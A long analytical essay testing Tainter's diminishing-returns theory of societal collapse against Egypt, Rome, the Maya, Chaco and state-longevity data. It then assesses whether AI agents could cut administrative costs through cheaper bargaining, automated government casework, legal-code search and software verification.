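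Some of that data now looks less certain. According to Middleton, later research found that people had stayed in most of the major cities of northern Mesopotamia, and one of Weiss's co-authors revised both her reading of the soil evidence and its date. For Egypt, Lawler reports that climate records from the Ethiopian highlands, a key source of the Nile, did not show a severe drought. Barta accepts that the climate was getting drier but thinks this accelerated changes already under way. Even if Weiss is right about the drought, Tainter could still ask why Egypt had survived earlier ones.

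A long decline before the end fits Tainter's theory, which predicts a slow loss of returns followed by a rapid loss of complexity. Two or three centuries of shrinking pyramids might be the slow loss of returns. It is more doubtful that the loss of complexity was rapid. In 1988 Tainter placed Egypt's breakdown in the fifty years after 2181 BC. If regional rulers had been gaining power since the twenty-fifth century BC, much of the change was too slow to count as collapse under his definition. The loss of the national government, which Barta doesn't deny, may still qualify, although the level of administration below it survived.

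It is also unclear how much ordinary Egyptians suffered. Tainter wrote of plundered tombs and royal women dressed in rags, and Leach accused him of letting his imagination run away with him. These details more likely came from Egyptian literature, such as the poems known as the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*. Kemp points out that the poems are far more about the rise of the poor than about war or hunger. They include complaints that servants speak freely and that people who once had nowhere to sleep now own beds.

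The graves support this reading, because ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. Kemp accepts that there was probably a drought and more fighting. But he finds little evidence for the mass starvation described in the tomb of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor who claimed that people in Upper Egypt were eating their children. Ankhtifi presented himself as their saviour, and he had gained power when the pharaoh lost it.

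Treating every collapse as a peaceful reorganisation would be an overcorrection. Middleton repeats the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins's warning that a word like "transition" can hide horrors. Sharratt (2023), in a review of research on the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse and disappearance. But she argues that too much emphasis on continuity hides how varied and changeable these periods were, and how creative people had to be to get through them. For example, finding the same style of pot above and below a layer of ash shows that the style survived, but the people who made the pots may have lost their homes and many of their relatives.

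The Hohokam of southern Arizona illustrate a problem with defining collapse by a strict time limit. They built vast irrigation canals around what is now Phoenix. Between 1250 and 1450 the population of the wider Southwest fell by as much as 75%, and the Hohokam canals and settlements eventually fell out of use. The archaeologist Randall McGuire told Lawler that this took 150 years or more, and wondered whether the Hohokam even knew it was a collapse. Any definition that requires a loss within a few decades would exclude a decline that slow, although hardly anything was left at the end. Another specialist, Paul Fish, doubts that the dates are good enough to tell how fast it happened.

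### Extraction instead of complexity

Kemp has no doubt that societies collapse, but he blames domination and inequality. He uses "Goliath" to mean a collection of hierarchies in which some people control the labour and energy of others, ultimately through violence. Rome was one, with emperors above subjects, masters above slaves and men above women. He also defines societal collapse more strictly than Tainter does, requiring government, the economy and population to all break down together, quickly and lastingly.

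In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp names three conditions for a Goliath to form: resources that are easy to see, steal and store; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and land that people can't easily leave. Grain meets the first condition well, because it ripens at a predictable time and keeps for years. Farmers in New Guinea grew bananas, yams and taro, which are much harder to hoard, and they never formed a state.

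Once a ruling group exists, its members compete for status and take more. Wealth buys soldiers and influence, which bring in more wealth. Kemp argues that this growing inequality weakens a society until it collapses.

Suppose two kingdoms each take a third of the harvest in tax. One spends it on canals and granaries, and the other on palaces and royal tombs. Kemp would expect the second to be more fragile. Tainter would probably agree, since farmers get little return from a palace. The two theories therefore overlap, and Kemp even called his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection to which Tainter also contributed, "Diminishing Returns on Extraction". They differ over a kingdom that shares its wealth fairly evenly but employs a great many officials. On Tainter's theory it could still become too expensive to survive, whereas Kemp's gives no reason to expect trouble.

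Some of the best evidence for Kemp comes from Tainter, who describes how the Abbasid caliphs taxed Mesopotamia, which they ruled from 750. Under the caliph al-Mahdi (775–785), farmers owed half their harvest plus extra payments, and officials sometimes demanded the tax before the crop was in. In the ninth century, the caliphs spent 46 years building a new capital at Samarra that stretched for 35 kilometres along the Tigris. Between 788 and 915, the state's revenue fell by 55%. By the eleventh century, the occupied area in parts of Mesopotamia had shrunk by 94%, so Leach was probably too hasty in doubting that there was evidence of depopulation in the region.

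Tainter attributes the disaster to mismanagement by the elite. The government either never heard that the farms were failing or ignored the news, and it responded to falling harvests by demanding more. Heavy taxes had left the farmers without reserves. This explanation closely resembles Kemp's, but complexity also played a part. The irrigation system had grown too large for local communities to maintain, so they relied on the state, and when civil war broke out nobody could keep it working.

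Kemp overgeneralises. *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's summary of one of his talks, attributes every major collapse, ancient and modern, to rising inequality. Yet Kemp told The Great Simplification that the Harappan cities show no sign of a dominance hierarchy, and they declined anyway. He describes the Mexican city of Teotihuacan as surprisingly equal after an apparent revolt against its rulers, at least judging by the size of its houses, but it collapsed too. Kemp could answer that neither place was a Goliath by then, but in that case his theory doesn't explain what happened to them.

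Kemp does have one advantage over Tainter, because archaeologists can estimate inequality by comparing houses and graves. These measures are imperfect, and Kemp stresses that the poor left far fewer traces than the rich.

Both theories also reflect their times. In a 2023 survey of explanations for collapse, Tainter observes that they go in and out of fashion with the issues of the day. A writer in the 2020s would naturally suspect inequality, just as one in the 1980s would suspect bureaucracy.

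Which of the two theories is right affects whether AI agents would help. If societies fell because rulers took too much, cheaper administration could make matters worse by making taxes cheaper to assess and collect. A caliph who saved money on tax collectors could have spent it on expanding Samarra. The farmers would have been safer only if some of the saving had reached them as lower taxes or better canals.

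## Did the cost of government bring down Rome, the Maya and Chaco?

Tainter worked out his theory most fully for the western Roman Empire, the lowland Maya cities, and the Chaco society of what is now New Mexico. If the cost of complexity brought them down, the burden on ordinary people should have grown before they collapsed. Places with a lighter burden, or more income to bear it, should also have survived similar shocks.

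### What Roman government cost

The Roman government took a smaller share of the economy than its reputation for heavy taxes suggests. *Size of the economy and the distribution of income in the Roman Empire* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) estimates that the empire's people earned the equivalent of nearly 20 billion sesterces a year, or almost 50 million tons of wheat. Central and local government took only a small part of this income. By one estimate, the imperial government's share was 5–7%, or 1 to 1.4 billion sesterces.

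These figures describe the empire at its height, before the crisis of the third century. A small share of output can also be a heavy burden on farmers with little to spare. If a family had to eat or replant 80% of its harvest, a tax of 6% would take 30% of what remained. If the government's costs then doubled while harvests stayed the same, the tax would take 60%. No one has good enough records to know how close the late empire came to that. But Tainter thinks landowning peasants paid a third of their crop in tax, which would have starved this family, so either peasants had more to spare or few of them paid the full rate for long.

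According to an estimate in World History Encyclopedia, the central government's salaried officials rose from fewer than 1,000 to 35,000 or more with the reforms of the late empire. Part of the increase is misleading, because earlier emperors had used slaves, freedmen and soldiers for much of their paperwork. The empire had about 45 million inhabitants, or some 1,300 for every salaried official, and nearly 19 soldiers for each official, so a hostile observer exaggerated when he complained that Diocletian's employees outnumbered the taxpayers.

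Whitby (2016) accepts that the late Roman empire had many features of a developed bureaucracy, such as full-time salaried officials in ranked hierarchies. But he thinks one might quibble with the historian A. H. M. Jones's description of it as a bureaucratic state "before all things". The ratio of soldiers to officials is a good reason to question that description.

Some of the largest expenses solved no administrative problem. According to a history Heller quotes in *The Source*, free grain and olive oil for the poor of Rome and Constantinople took up a quarter or more of the budget. Emperors kept both cities artificially large because they wanted a great capital. This looks more like the spending on display that Kemp blames, though Tainter could call it the cost of keeping the capital loyal.

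### Deserted farms

If taxes drove peasants off the land, they should have abandoned farms throughout the heavily taxed provinces before the invaders arrived. Roman laws and tax records do refer to deserted land, and Tainter relies on them, particularly for the imperial estates in Africa.

Archaeologists can check the texts with field surveys, in which they walk across ploughed land, collect broken pottery and date each scatter. In much of North Africa and Syria, they have found that the countryside was at least as busy in the fourth century as before. In northern Gaul and parts of Italy, many farms disappeared. All these regions paid taxes to the same kind of government, so taxes alone can't explain why some emptied and others prospered. Northern Gaul lay close to the frontier and had suffered repeated raids.

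The African records may be compatible with the surveys. An official who listed an estate as deserted was recording that nobody paid tax on it, but people may still have been farming it. Landowners also had a reason to claim that their worst fields were empty. Surveys have weaknesses too. Middleton warns that archaeologists may count sites as neighbours when people lived in them at different times, and that a change in how people lived can make settlements harder to find. A family that moved from a tiled farmhouse to a wooden hut would leave almost nothing for a survey to find.

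So the surveys don't support a general flight from the land, although they leave room for one in particular districts.

### The loss of Africa and the survival of the East

In 429 the Vandals, a Germanic people, crossed from Spain to North Africa, and in 439 they captured Carthage. The western Roman government lost one of its richest sources of tax, and the city of Rome lost its main supply of free grain and oil. In 444 the emperor Valentinian III introduced a sales tax of about 4% and admitted that existing revenue could not feed and clothe the army. He met a new problem with a new tax, much as Tainter would expect, but the problem was the loss of his best province to an enemy.

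Tainter's point about reserves helps explain why this loss was fatal when Rome had recovered from so many others. If the western government had been spending 95 of every 100 it collected, losing a province that paid a quarter of its taxes would have left it with 75 to cover costs of 95. A government spending only 70 would have survived the loss.

But the same example also counts against Tainter's argument. A government that spends 95 out of 100 can last for centuries if it keeps its provinces. High costs made the loss of Africa more dangerous, but they didn't cause the Vandals to capture Carthage.

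The eastern half of the empire is the best available comparison. It had much the same taxes, laws and ranks of officials as the west, and it too kept a large army and gave free food to the poor in its capital. The east survived the fifth century, even after spending a fortune in 468 on a fleet that the Vandals burned when it tried to retake Africa. This suggests that these institutions had not become too expensive in themselves.

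Geography helped protect the east. Constantinople got its grain from Egypt, which armies crossing the Danube could not reach, and the city's walls and the straits beside it kept them out of Asia. The east was also at peace with Persia for most of the century. *Economic Collapse as Deinstitutionalization Process*, a survey of hundreds of claims about why Rome fell, describes the east as more prosperous and stable, and notes that most studies still treat invasion and the failure to defend the frontiers as main factors in the west's fall.

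Tainter can fairly reply that richer provinces could support the same institutions more easily, since his theory is about costs relative to benefits. But then the difference is due to the provinces' wealth and safety, with very little of it due to the number of officials.

Invasions can also succeed against an empire that isn't decaying. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (Jones, 2021) uses a game in which players divide their resources between producing wealth and fighting over it. In a simple two-player version, an empire has 100 units and its neighbour has 60. What they produce goes into a common pot, which they share in proportion to what each spends on fighting. Each does best by spending 40 on fighting, so the empire produces 60, the neighbour produces 20, and each takes 40 from the pot. The empire began much richer but ends up no better off than its neighbour, because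 each soldier is one fewer worker producing wealth. Jones's full model has many players and produces a long decline in complexity without any growth in bureaucracy. It has more trouble explaining why the richer eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half.

The aftermath of Rome's fall is hard to fit to any general theory. Ross (1993) argues in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair* that the fall of the western empire doesn't match what Tainter and Renfrew expect of a collapse, such as less trade, less specialised work and no more great buildings. That seems too strong, because trade shrank badly and some regions lost much of their engineering skill. But the losses were very uneven. Lawler reports that archaeologists have found villages in north-eastern England that kept Roman ways while their neighbours quickly gave up Latin, Roman kitchenware and Roman building methods.

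### The Maya cities

Tainter thinks rivalry ruined the Maya cities. If he is right, we should find that the cities put more and more labour into monuments and war until their people could no longer bear it, and that smaller communities that stayed out of the competition did better.

The end was quick in some places. Maya kings put up dated monuments to mark the end of each period of about twenty years. By one long-standing count, they did so in 19 cities in the southern lowlands in 790, in 12 in 810 and in only three in 830. These dates are evidence of what happened to the kings, however, and farmers could stay in a city long after the last monument was carved.

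It is less clear that the monuments were a crushing burden. In 1995 the archaeologists David Webster and Jennifer Kirker estimated the labour that went into the buildings of Copán, a Maya city in Honduras, and concluded that its population could have supplied far more than the buildings required. This is one of the few attempts to measure a burden that Tainter's theory depends on, and the result is evidence against the theory. But Copán was only one city, and besides supplying labour for buildings, farmers fed the royal court and fought in its wars.

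Drought is the main rival explanation. Richardson Gill, a Texas businessman and archaeologist, argued that the worst drought in 7,000 years struck the Yucatán Peninsula between 800 and 1000, according to Lawler. Newer records are much more precise. In 2025 Daniel James and colleagues analysed a stalagmite from a cave in northern Yucatán and identified eight wet-season droughts of at least three years each between 871 and 1021, the longest lasting 13 years. As Roman notes, the Maya had reservoirs, terraces and raised fields to cope with unreliable rain, but these would have been little use in a drought that long.

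Most of the southern cities had stopped putting up monuments by 871, so the droughts recorded in the stalagmite can't have started the south's decline. They may explain more about the northern cities, which lasted longer.

Archaeologists also disagree about how far the damage spread. Elizabeth Graham of University College London told Lawler that "there's not a blip" in the areas she has dug along the coast of Belize, about 300 kilometres from the major inland centres. At Lamanai and Tipu, skeletons show no increase in poor nutrition, the population seems to have been steady, and people kept maintaining their terraces and dams and making fine pottery. Graham suspects that archaeologists have missed other settlements like these because low mounds are hard to spot in tropical forest.

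Stephen Houston of Brown University digs in inland areas such as northern Guatemala, where he says "there absolutely is a collapse". He thinks the cities became unattractive places to live, largely because they had lost their elite, and that "people voted with their feet" rather than dying in the streets.

Graham and Houston work in different places, so both can be right, and the contrast between those places fits Tainter's argument fairly well. Lamanai and Tipu were smaller than the inland cities and presumably had less expensive rulers. But Lamanai stands beside a large lagoon, so its people would have had water in a dry year whatever their rulers cost. To separate the two explanations, archaeologists would need to compare small communities that lacked a reliable water supply with large cities that had one.

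In Houston's account, people left the cities because the elite had disappeared. This fits poorly with Tainter's explanation, because if the royal courts had been mainly a burden, the cities should have been more pleasant without them. Houston's account suggests that rulers still provided something people valued, such as protection, markets or festivals.

### Chaco and its harvests

From about 850 to the early 1100s, people in Chaco Canyon built "great houses" of stone and timber, some with hundreds of rooms. An article quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo peoples' largest buildings as the biggest in the United States and Canada, earthworks aside, until Chicago's metal-framed skyscrapers. The builders used some 200,000 timbers and carried many of them from mountains more than 70 kilometres away.

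Tainter believes the great houses coordinated a system for sharing food. Rain in the region is patchy, so a village with a good harvest could help one whose crop had failed. Sharing helps less when the villages' harvests tend to rise and fall together. If n villages of equal size each have a harvest that typically varies by 40%, and the correlation between their harvests is r, the group's total harvest typically varies by 40% × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

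| Communities | Unrelated harvests (r = 0) | Similar harvests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 10% | 29% |
| 64 | 5% | 29% |

Every new member makes the group safer when harvests are unrelated, though by less each time. If harvests are similar, going from 16 communities to 64 adds almost no safety but gives the organisers four times as many communities to deal with. Tainter argues that something like this happened at Chaco, where new members resembled existing ones as the network filled up, and some communities eventually decided that belonging was no longer worth the labour.

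Chaco is one of Tainter's clearest examples of a falling marginal return, and his explanation can be tested. If he is right, Chaco should have weakened before the drought that ended it and survived earlier droughts that were just as bad.

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers used tree rings from the timbers of ancient settlements across much of the Southwest. The outermost ring shows when the tree was cut, so the number of trees cut each year is a rough measure of building. Tree rings also record temperature and rainfall, from which the researchers estimated how much of the area could grow maize each year. The series runs from 500 to 1300 and covers five transformations, in which people gave up many of their settlements, building styles and customs.

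The researchers looked for "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. If a society recovers from half of the remaining disruption from a bad harvest each year, only an eighth is left after three years. If it recovers from just a tenth each year, nearly three-quarters is left. Slow recovery makes each year resemble the one before, which researchers can measure.

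The researchers removed the long-term trend in tree-cutting, then moved a 60-year window along the series and calculated how closely each year's deviation from the trend matched the previous year's. They used a 20-year window for the last two stretches, which were short. In four of the five cases, the resemblance between successive years increased as the transformation approached. To test whether chance could explain this, they made 1,000 randomised versions of each series with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations. The combined probability of getting such a pattern by chance was 0.0038.

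At the end of Pueblo II, the period when the great houses of Chaco flourished, building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s. The region had also come through earlier bad maize years as severe as those at the end. Tainter would predict both findings, and they make it hard to blame the drought alone. Climate did matter, though, since people generally built more after several good years for maize.

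But the tree rings show instability, not its cause. Scheffer and colleagues list the cost of complexity as one possible cause, along with smaller harvests per person, longer walks to the fields, the exhaustion of local resources and growing inequality. There is independent evidence for inequality. In south-western Colorado, differences in wealth between households peaked late in Pueblo II, followed by a peak in violence. The case therefore fits Kemp's explanation as well as Tainter's. The data also cover a region much larger than Chaco Canyon, and the researchers picked the start of each collapse by eye.

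Slowing down also occurs in much simpler societies. Scheffer and colleagues cite other researchers who found it before population collapses among the farmers of Neolithic Europe, who had no states or officials. Evidently, a society can lose its ability to recover even if it has no expensive government.

The Four Corners region, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet, emptied more than a century after the end of Chaco, though popular accounts often confuse the two. Building stopped in the 1270s and 1280s, and the remaining farmers moved south and south-east during a severe downturn in the climate. This was the one transformation without a clear warning in the tree rings, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute it to the climate and to outside pressures. A new way of life taking shape in the northern Rio Grande valley also attracted people. There is little sign here that government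 had become too expensive.

### Do states weaken with age?

If institutions pile up over time, as Tainter argues, older states should be more likely to fall than younger ones. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study also led by Marten Scheffer, tested this on a larger sample of 324 premodern states. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), the Santa Fe Institute's summary, calls the study the first quantitative support for the idea that states lose resilience over time.

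The team used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at different ages, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. If the risk had been a constant 0.5% a year, states would have lasted 200 years on average, and a new state would have had the same 78% chance of surviving the next 50 years as one that was already three centuries old. The results were similar for states in Europe, the Americas and China, and for a second set of 291 societies from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies.

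The rising risk fits Tainter's theory, but the levelling off fits less well, because a state that keeps adding institutions should keep getting weaker. Tainter might reply that states that reached 200 years had already simplified or found new resources. As weaker states disappeared, sturdier ones would make up more of the sample and hold the average risk down. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, one of the researchers, similarly says that the societies that lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

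The rise may partly reflect missing data. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state that fell soon after it formed may have left too few traces for anyone to list it. Seshat mostly samples the past at intervals of 100 years, so its compilers could miss a state that formed and fell in between. They might also classify a short-lived government, such as England's eleven-year republic, as a period of revolution. Such omissions would make young states look safer than they were.

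Wand built a model in which states die out at a constant risk, but short-lived ones are likely to be missing from the data. The number of recorded states that lasted t years is proportional to e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the risk and the second factor is the chance that a state of that age gets into the data. If b is 0.01 per year, for example, a state that lasted 20 years has an 18% chance of appearing, while one that lasted 200 years has an 86% chance.

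Wand compared the two models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The original model, in which risk rises with age, did better by only about 1.1 points on the main dataset, too little to choose between them. The gap was slightly larger on the Seshat data. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the original result, but we can't yet tell whether states become more fragile with age. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires found a constant risk.

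Kemp compiled the main dataset, which is described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). In it, a state can "end" through a full breakdown of its institutions, a coup that installs a new dynasty, or a change in its form of government. Rome's change from a republic to an empire counts as an ending, although the Roman state went on to become more complex. Kemp left out all city-states and some societies whose dates or status as states were too uncertain. The Maya are among those excluded, so the dataset can't be used to test one of Tainter's own cases.

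Most importantly, a state's age does not measure the cost of its government. The survival curve would look the same whether 200-year-old states had bloated administrations, exhausted soil or greedy aristocracies. Seshat records signs of complexity, such as the number of levels in a government and whether it used writing, but not how much labour or grain they consumed. Schunck and colleagues, who built the network model of Tainter's theory, acknowledge that evidence on how complexity changed over time is scarce. Nobody has yet compared the cost of institutions with what people got from them across many fallen and surviving societies.

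### What remains of the theory

Tainter's more modest claim, that a society with high fixed costs and no reserves can fall to a shock it would once have survived, is reasonably well supported. It helps explain why the loss of Africa was so disastrous for the western empire, and it is consistent with the slow recoveries in the Pueblo tree rings. His stronger claim is that diminishing returns on complexity make societies vulnerable in the first place. The evidence doesn't establish that for any of his three cases. It is weakest for Rome, where the east kept the same expensive institutions and survived, and for Copán, where the buildings seem to have been within the society's means. Chaco is the most promising case, but no one has measured how many resources its food-sharing system used or how much hunger it prevented.

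None of the three is a good example of a society ruined by administrative work. The Maya and Chaco had nothing like a modern civil service, and cheaper administration would not have replaced the tax revenue that the western Roman emperors lost when they lost Africa. Cheaper administration could matter far more in a country where administration takes up a large share of people's working time.

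## The case that AI agents make complexity cheaper

Much of the work in a modern economy consists of arranging other work. People compare suppliers, draft contracts, check invoices, fill in forms and read other people's forms. If AI agents could do this for a small fraction of what it costs now, a society could keep its institutions and free most of the labour it now needs to run them. The evidence for this is much better in some areas than in others.

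### Searching, bargaining and monitoring

Economists use "transaction costs" to mean the effort of arranging a deal, as opposed to the price of the goods. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that these costs are central to shaping organisations. A company employs a bookkeeper, for example, because finding, haggling with and checking up on a new one every morning would cost more than the bookkeeping itself.

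In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could do most of this arranging very cheaply. They could find out prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Agents would also make it worth doing things that nobody bothers with now. Suppose a council official needs a boiler repaired, and each quote takes an hour of her time, which costs £30. She stops at three quotes because she expects a fourth to save less than £30 on average. An agent that gets quotes for 10p each might collect forty.

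Agents could also make it practical to organise markets in better ways. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching two groups, such as applicants and employers. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who try their next choice, until the rejections stop. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. But the method requires everyone to rank all their options. Someone who ranked 1,000 jobs by comparing them in pairs would need about 8,500 comparisons, which would take almost 24 hours at ten seconds each. An agent that knew the person's tastes could produce the ranking for them.

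Most of this is still a forecast. Shahidi and colleagues say that agents shop and negotiate imperfectly, and that nobody yet knows whether people will be better off overall. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and employers may receive more applications than they can handle because sending one takes no effort. Obadia (2026) makes a stronger claim in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writing that AI "is collapsing" transaction costs.

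Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, extends the argument to government. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Krier argues that governments ban or tax things like diesel fumes largely because the people who breathe them can't easily find the polluter and agree on a price. Suppose a child with asthma lives on a delivery lorry's route. The family's agent would quote a high price for driving past, and the lorry's agent would either pay the residents a "clean air fee" or choose another route. A neighbour in labour could drive to hospital without paying.

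Krier answers the obvious objections by arguing that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies in computing, and that the state could give poor people a basic agent, much as it gives defendants a lawyer. Under Krier's proposal, voters would still decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with a right to pollute. The state would enforce the contracts and forbid anything too dangerous to put a price on, such as making a pandemic virus.

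But this scheme would make society more complex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traffic ban on one street costs £5,000 a year in signs and cameras. If 500 vehicles a day each had to make a deal with 200 households, the street would need 36.5 million deals a year. At a tenth of a penny each, they would cost £36,500, and at a hundredth of a penny, £3,650. Krier suggests that agents could group together by neighbourhood, which would mean far fewer deals. Even so, the street would now depend on payment systems, reputation scores and courts. Residents might get a much better result than under the ban, but they would need all of these to keep working.

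### Running an office

The boldest predictions are about government offices. In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) expect that "Bureaucracy melts away" once agents take over back-office work. Older software could automate only cases that followed fixed rules and used structured data. Many government files are scanned letters, handwritten notes or entries in incompatible databases, so a person has had to read them. Agents can read them too, which could spare governments the enormous job of cleaning up their records first.

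An office would give its agents a target instead of a procedure. It might tell them to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing the zoning and climate rules, or to decide routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy. Officials would handle the unusual cases and adjust the targets. At 97% accuracy, an office that decides a million claims a year gets 30,000 of them wrong, which is an improvement only if its staff now get more wrong. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge being relatively optimistic about reliability, and they leave AI safety and dependence on suppliers for later editions.

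The British government has published measurements for a much narrower task, sorting the public's replies to consultations into themes. This can take officials months. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

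Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favors the tool, because it could match either group. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it penalizes both missed themes and wrongly added ones, with 1 being a perfect match. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, slightly higher than the 0.74 the groups scored against each other.

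The experts on the water review spent 22 hours checking 50,000 replies, or about 1.6 seconds per reply. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation, in which reviewers typically took 23 seconds per reply and changed the themes for 40% of them. At that pace, 50,000 replies would take about 320 hours, so the experts on the water review can't have checked every reply that closely. This may be fine for a consultation, since the corrections in the Scottish trial hardly affected which themes ranked highest. But it would be a poor way to check benefit claims, where every error affects a particular person.

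The potential savings are also small. The UK government puts the cost of sorting replies by hand at £20 million a year. If Consult saved all of that, it would be less than a two-thousandth of the £45 billion the government hopes to save by modernising public services. Officials are still testing Consult on a few live consultations and plan a wider release in 2027.

AI that only assists officials reaches far more of them but saves each one little time. A trial of Microsoft's Copilot suggested it could save an official two weeks a year, or roughly 4% of their working time. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents to the civil service's 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week.

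Turning a successful trial into a national service has been harder. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review by Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that departments ran useful pilots. Probation staff, for example, used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings. But the review also found that expanding the pilots was slow and resource-intensive, and that departments kept duplicating each other's work. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed a tool that does much the same job as Consult. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* also found accurate results and considerable savings under human review. Each tool needs its own developers, evaluations and security checks, and a figure like £240 excludes those costs.

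### Getting rid of old rules

When an AI agent processes a form, the form is still required. AI could also help governments find rules to abolish, which would be simplification in the strict sense.

Legislators often require departments to write regular reports, and these requirements can stay in force after people lose interest in reading the reports. In San Francisco, the municipal code and the supervisors' resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person more than six months of full-time work. The office therefore worked with RegLab, a research group at Stanford University that had built a legal search tool called STARA.

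According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), STARA first splits a legal code into separate provisions and records where each one belongs. It then attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent clauses that each provision depends on, since a line such as "the director shall submit it annually" would be meaningless without them. A language model then decides whether each provision fits the user's question. In tests such as listing every report that Congress demands, STARA found nearly all the relevant provisions, including hundreds that the best human lists had missed, with few false hits.

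The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has publicised the project, reports that STARA did the search in 20 minutes for about 86 cents, while the same task took two people at least eight hours and cost $3,000. San Francisco's lawyers then checked the findings by hand and consulted the departments. According to Stanford RegLab (2025), they proposed deleting or merging over a third of the required reports. NVIDIA counts nearly 500 reports in total and says 140 would be deleted entirely.

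Deciding what to cut took much longer. RegLab described the proposed ordinance in August 2025, and the city's Board of Supervisors passed it in July 2026, by seven votes to four. Opponents thought the 362-page ordinance covered too much for a single vote. Mission Local (2026) reports that Supervisor Myrna Melgar asked whether the city should still be tracking whether women earn as much as men. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) describes a clause that would weaken oversight of surveillance technology. City leaders remained divided after the vote over whether such reports get in the way of work or help residents take part in government, according to Omachi (2026) in *In City Hall, Is Paperwork a Burden or a Boon for Engagement?*

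STARA can find a reporting duty but can't assess how useful the report is. A surveillance report that nobody opens for nine years may be very useful in the tenth. The savings may also be modest. If each of the 140 reports took one person a week every year, abolishing them all would save about three full-time jobs' worth of work. Still, Tainter considers deliberate simplification very rare, and one practical obstacle to it is that nobody knows what all the rules are. A search with STARA removes that obstacle and costs less than a dollar, so a city could repeat it every year.

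### Software that nobody understands

Some rules exist only in old software. A pension office, for example, might run on a program that a contractor wrote in 1979. The program pays a supplement to certain widows, but nobody in the office knows why, and the contractor has died. The staff are afraid to change the program, so they build new systems around it, and each addition makes the next change harder.

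An AI model can read such a program and explain in plain language what each part does. Programmers can then write a replacement, run both versions on thousands of past cases and look into every payment that differs. Anthropic's engineers already use its models for software migrations, but the company was founded in 2021, so its own code is much newer than a program written in 1979.

A mathematical proof can establish that a program will never fail in a particular way on any input the proof covers, while testing shows only that the program worked on the cases somebody tried. If the proof is in a suitable format, a separate program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

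AI models could make such proofs much cheaper. seL4's proof covers everything the system's core is supposed to do, but even a far narrower proof would be useful. It might show, for instance, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors cause many security holes, and few organisations could afford to have people write such a proof by hand.

Proofs would help the pension office replace its program safely, as long as somebody had correctly written down what the program should do. If the specification left out the widows' supplement, even a fully verified program would underpay every widow entitled to it.

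### Better returns on research

Tainter is most pessimistic about technology when he discusses research. He accepts that technology could solve the problems of industrial societies, but expects the research to take a growing share of national income. One of his examples is a sugar-processing plant where removing all the organic waste costs 100 times as much as removing 30% of it.

AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists. If the same happened across the sciences, each discovery would need fewer researchers, and the long decline in patents per scientist that Tainter describes could reverse. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build a laboratory or recruit patients. An AI model might suggest a promising drug in an afternoon, but a trial might still have to follow patients for five years. The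 sugar plant would also still need new equipment, however quickly somebody designed it. The returns on research would therefore probably rise first in fields where progress depends mainly on ideas, and much later in farming, medicine and energy.

### AI as another kind of institution

Bureaucracies and markets are ways of processing information. A tax form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes, and the price of wheat sums up harvests, wars and shipping delays in one number. Millions of strangers can deal with one another only because these systems leave almost everything out. AI models also simplify, by compressing huge collections of text and records into patterns, and they tend to do worst on whatever was rare in the collection. On this view, AI is a social technology like bureaucracies and markets, rather than something outside bureaucracy that can replace it, and it will create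 new coordination problems as well as solve old ones.

An office that wants 90% of its permits approved within ten days may receive an application to build forty homes on land that floods about once a century. No calculation can settle how much flood risk forty homes justify, and the developer, the neighbours and the people who need somewhere to live will disagree. At present, officials handle such conflicts by arguing with one another and with the applicants, and they often revise the policy as they do so. If an agent takes over, somebody has to decide beforehand how much each goal counts, or the agent will decide without anyone noticing. Developers will also learn what the agent tends to approve and write their applications to suit it, so the office will need people to catch them.

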